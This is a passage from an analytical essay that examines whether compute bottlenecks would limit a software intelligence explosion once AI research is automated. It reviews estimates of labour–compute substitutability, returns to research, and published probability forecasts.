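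The choice between counting raw compute and counting near-frontier experiments as the input depends on whether algorithmic gains are scale-dependent. Counting raw compute assumes that a 10^20 FLOP experiment is as informative when the largest run takes 10^26 FLOP as when it takes 10^21. This is reasonable if gains are the same at every scale, or if researchers can extrapolate how they change. Counting near-frontier experiments assumes that useful experiments must grow in size in proportion to the largest runs.

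The answer may lie between these two positions. In Barnett's catalogue of innovations, the compute used for a typical discovery grew about two thirds as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the training compute of notable models, and the compute that research requires may have grown even more slowly.

Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates depend on the crude assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time would.

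The near-frontier estimate is especially sensitive to the assumption that research compute stays in a constant ratio to training compute, because this means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong". If research compute grew more slowly than training compute, companies ran fewer near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, which would mean that labour is a better substitute for compute than the estimate implies. Faster growth in research compute would mean that labour is a worse substitute.

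The assumption also makes the statistical fit look better than it is. The second regression uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee, but the research compute figures are training compute divided by three. That leaves little to explain except headcount, so it is not surprising that the regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

The raw-compute estimate drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 would make labour and compute weak complements. At equal weights, adding labour while compute stays fixed could then speed up research by a factor of at most roughly 300.

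*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes these findings as inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about the quantity on which the elasticity depends.

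### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, higher than most estimates from the rest of the economy. One of his reasons is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so effective compute can grow without more chips.

One objection is that the company's best model also improves, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of the company's compute. That would require AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolation, which is possible but hard to predict from past data. With a fixed stock of chips, the gap in compute between small experiments and the largest run would at least not grow. If the largest run stays at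 10^26 FLOP, an experiment of 10^22 FLOP remains one ten-thousandth of its size.

Davidson also points out that near-frontier experiments became scarcer for ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But larger training runs produced much of the measured progress by increasing the transformer's advantage over older designs. The rate of new discoveries could therefore have fallen considerably without slowing measured progress. However, this argument relies on a comparison of LSTMs and transformers, which leaves out most progress in data and all of post-training.

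Events since 2024 also fit a bottleneck. The largest training runs grew slowly while companies' total compute kept growing quickly, so near-frontier experiments probably became more plentiful, and progress sped up. Reasoning models and help from AI could also explain the faster progress, so this is weak evidence, but the record no longer clearly favours Davidson.

Economic estimates of ρ describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become more intelligent or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard models imply enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford,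 who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

This is a good reason not to rely on estimates from manufacturing. It could raise the ceiling a long way but not remove it, since even excellent researchers may need to test their ideas. It also means a large number of mediocre AI researchers may achieve little. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study from July 2026 in which an agent worked on speeding up the training of a small GPT model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its returns levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

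In a CES function where research labour and compute are complements, the scarcer input limits output. Davidson suggests that AI research may instead have several routes to progress, only one of which needs to avoid the compute bottleneck. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software around a model, or use a model's output to train its successor.

This is right if the routes are alternatives to each other. If they improve different parts of the same system, the part that nobody improves becomes the bottleneck. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute in a training run, and AI researchers can reduce the compute for only one of them. Even if they cut it to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

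Companies may have found so many innovations that favour large runs because they expected to keep making larger runs, a possibility that Davidson's essay does not consider. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of the runs those chips allow. The experiment with yearly recipes and text collections shows that progress does occur at small scale. But few leading researchers were trying to improve models of that size, so it is hard to say how fast progress would be if more of them tried.

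Davidson gives the most weight to his argument that one route is enough, and nearly as much to the argument that most economic estimates imply an implausibly low top speed. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could probably speed up software progress at least tenfold, because they could improve every part of the training process at once, run smaller experiments and stop most of them early. But many of these savings can be made only once, so they support a large initial speed-up more strongly than continued acceleration.

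A better reason to distrust a low ρ is that the formula treats labour and compute alike, so at ρ = −0.4 even unlimited compute would make today's researchers only six times as fast. By one forum commenter's estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, and research labour 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Given that growth, if ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weights today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up research by only about 1%. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two inputs had come into balance just as the forecast begins.

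### Estimates of how much less compute would slow research

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast if the number and quality of human researchers stayed the same. This corresponds to a Cobb-Douglas formula in which compute has an exponent of about 0.43, since 5^0.43 is about 2.

Greenblatt expects that the same cut would slow progress about 3.5-fold if AI did all the research. AI researchers run on chips too, so the company would lose researchers as well as experiments. For the same reason, a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot simply add AI labour and leave experiment compute unchanged. If it moved half of its experiment chips to running AI researchers, it could run only half as many experiments.

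Estimates like these are weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling. With equal weights, a fivefold cut in compute slows research 2.2-fold at ρ = 0, 2.4-fold at −0.2 and 2.5-fold at −0.4. Nobody can guess the slowdown accurately enough to tell these three cases apart.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Doubling labour multiplies speed by 1.41 at ρ = 0 and by 1.38 at ρ = −0.4, so the answers would do little to distinguish between these values too. They also propose a more expensive experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be more informative if the amounts differed by a factor of 100 or more.

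### Returns to research when compute is fixed

Even if labour can replace compute to some extent, progress will slow if ideas become harder to find too quickly. The returns to research, r, measure this balance. A common model of software efficiency A and research effort E is

growth of A per year = A^(1−β) × E^λ

up to a constant factor. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up research, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder. The returns are r = λ/β. If AI does all the research and E rises in proportion to A, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

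Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025, using publications to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. Tadepalli gives the figure as 1.89 (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) for language models and 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) for computer vision.

Using average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. They assume that there are no other bottlenecks and that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast (2^1.4), although researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and the same r, the acceleration would take about three years.

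In the past, researchers had more compute for experiments every year. Ho and Whitfill estimated what would happen without that growth by assuming a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which each input's exponent equals its share of spending. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which puts compute's share at 59%. Adjusting for staff outside research and for pay in shares raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, about two thirds, so if only labour grows, r falls to a third of its original value.

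This reduces the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Both are well below 1, though the upper end of the interval for language models is still slightly above 1. The reduction would be smaller if labour and compute were better substitutes than the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes. If they were complements, even a high r would not be enough for runaway growth.

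In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho made a further correction to past estimates of r, which credited researchers with all software progress, including gains that came from using old innovations in larger training runs. Removing those gains lowers r. But most estimates also assumed that software improved threefold a year, and Ho now thinks tenfold is closer, which raises r. He says the faster rate raises r several-fold, but by the usual formula r roughly doubles, because the logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times the logarithm of 3.

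The table combines these corrections. It uses Ho and Whitfill's second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, which gives a lower r than their count of publications. Total research input grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year on this measure.

| Yearly software progress | r if labour and experiment compute both grow | r if experiment compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
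| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from larger training runs | 1.0 | 0.33 |

With experiment compute fixed, r stays below 1 even if software improves tenfold a year and none of the gain comes from larger runs. For r to reach 1, software would have to improve about 30-fold a year. Ho considers the net effect of the corrections unclear, but he now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before.

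Davidson and Thomas Houlden make a more optimistic calculation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with a median estimate of 1.2 for the returns to software research. They start from 1.4, the figure for computer vision. They double this to 2.8 because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits.

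Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to correct for scale-dependence. They multiplied it by 9/16 because one estimate found that efficiency in image classification doubled every 9 months, while another that held capability fixed found that it doubled only every 16 months. Forethought later found a similar ratio for language models, where progress at fixed compute was about half as fast. Ho overlooks this adjustment when he says he knows of no model that includes the effect.

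The main disagreement is over how much to reduce r to account for experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two thirds. With the larger cut, Davidson and Houlden's median would have been about 0.5. They justify the smaller cut partly by noting that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number had not grown in the past. But Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity close to 0 when they used near-frontier experiments as the input, and the simulation assumes an elasticity of 1. If near-frontier experiments matter most, then, a smaller cut is easier to justify, but a hard ceiling is also more likely.

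In a 2026 analysis, Tadepalli argues that what matters is how efficiently models run, because this determines how many AI researchers fit on a given stock of chips. He estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, an explosion requires a high enough r and also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, so it tests whether AI labour can replace human labour but not whether it can replace experiments.

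Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in Tadepalli's results, more than all the other inputs together. Measuring how efficiently models run does not entirely avoid scale-dependence, because small models improve partly by learning from larger ones.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise.

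The 15% threshold assumes that software improves threefold a year and that all the improvement comes from research. If it improves tenfold instead, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. If half of the tenfold progress came from larger training runs, the threshold returns to 15%. In this calculation, then, whether the feedback loop already sustains itself depends on how much of past progress was scale-dependent.

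### Published probabilities

Three forecasts come with probabilities, all for a world in which AI has automated AI research. They define the outcome differently.

| Forecast | Outcome on fixed hardware | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, April 2025 | Effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year | 10 to 40% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than three years of AI progress in under a year | About 60% |
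| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | More than ten years of AI progress in under a year | About 20% |
| Ho, February 2026 | Software efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year | About 15% |

The 60% figure is consistent with the lower ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a 1,000-fold increase is three years of progress and a 100,000-fold increase is five. By their simulation, the chance of five years of progress in one year should be between 20% and 60%, which overlaps with Davidson's earlier range.

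Davidson and Ho disagree more than they appear to. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a 100,000-fold increase from software alone would require ten years' worth of software progress in one year. Ho estimates that software progress is tenfold a year, so the same increase would require only five years' worth. Ho is therefore considering a smaller acceleration than Davidson, yet he gives it only a 15% chance, mainly because he expects strong compute bottlenecks.

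A speed-up of this kind could happen even if r is not above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They treat six years of software progress as equivalent to three years of overall progress. At a constant eight times the old pace, those six years would take nine months. With a larger initial speed-up, the same progress could fit into a year even if the pace were slowing down.

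Compressing years of software progress into one requires a high enough ceiling on the speed of research. If ρ were −0.4 and labour and compute had equal weights, research could never go more than about 5.7 times as fast, so six years of progress would take more than a year however many researchers worked on it. Ho's five years of progress in one year would be barely possible. If ρ were −0.2, the ceiling would be 32 times, which would allow all of these outcomes as long as ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.
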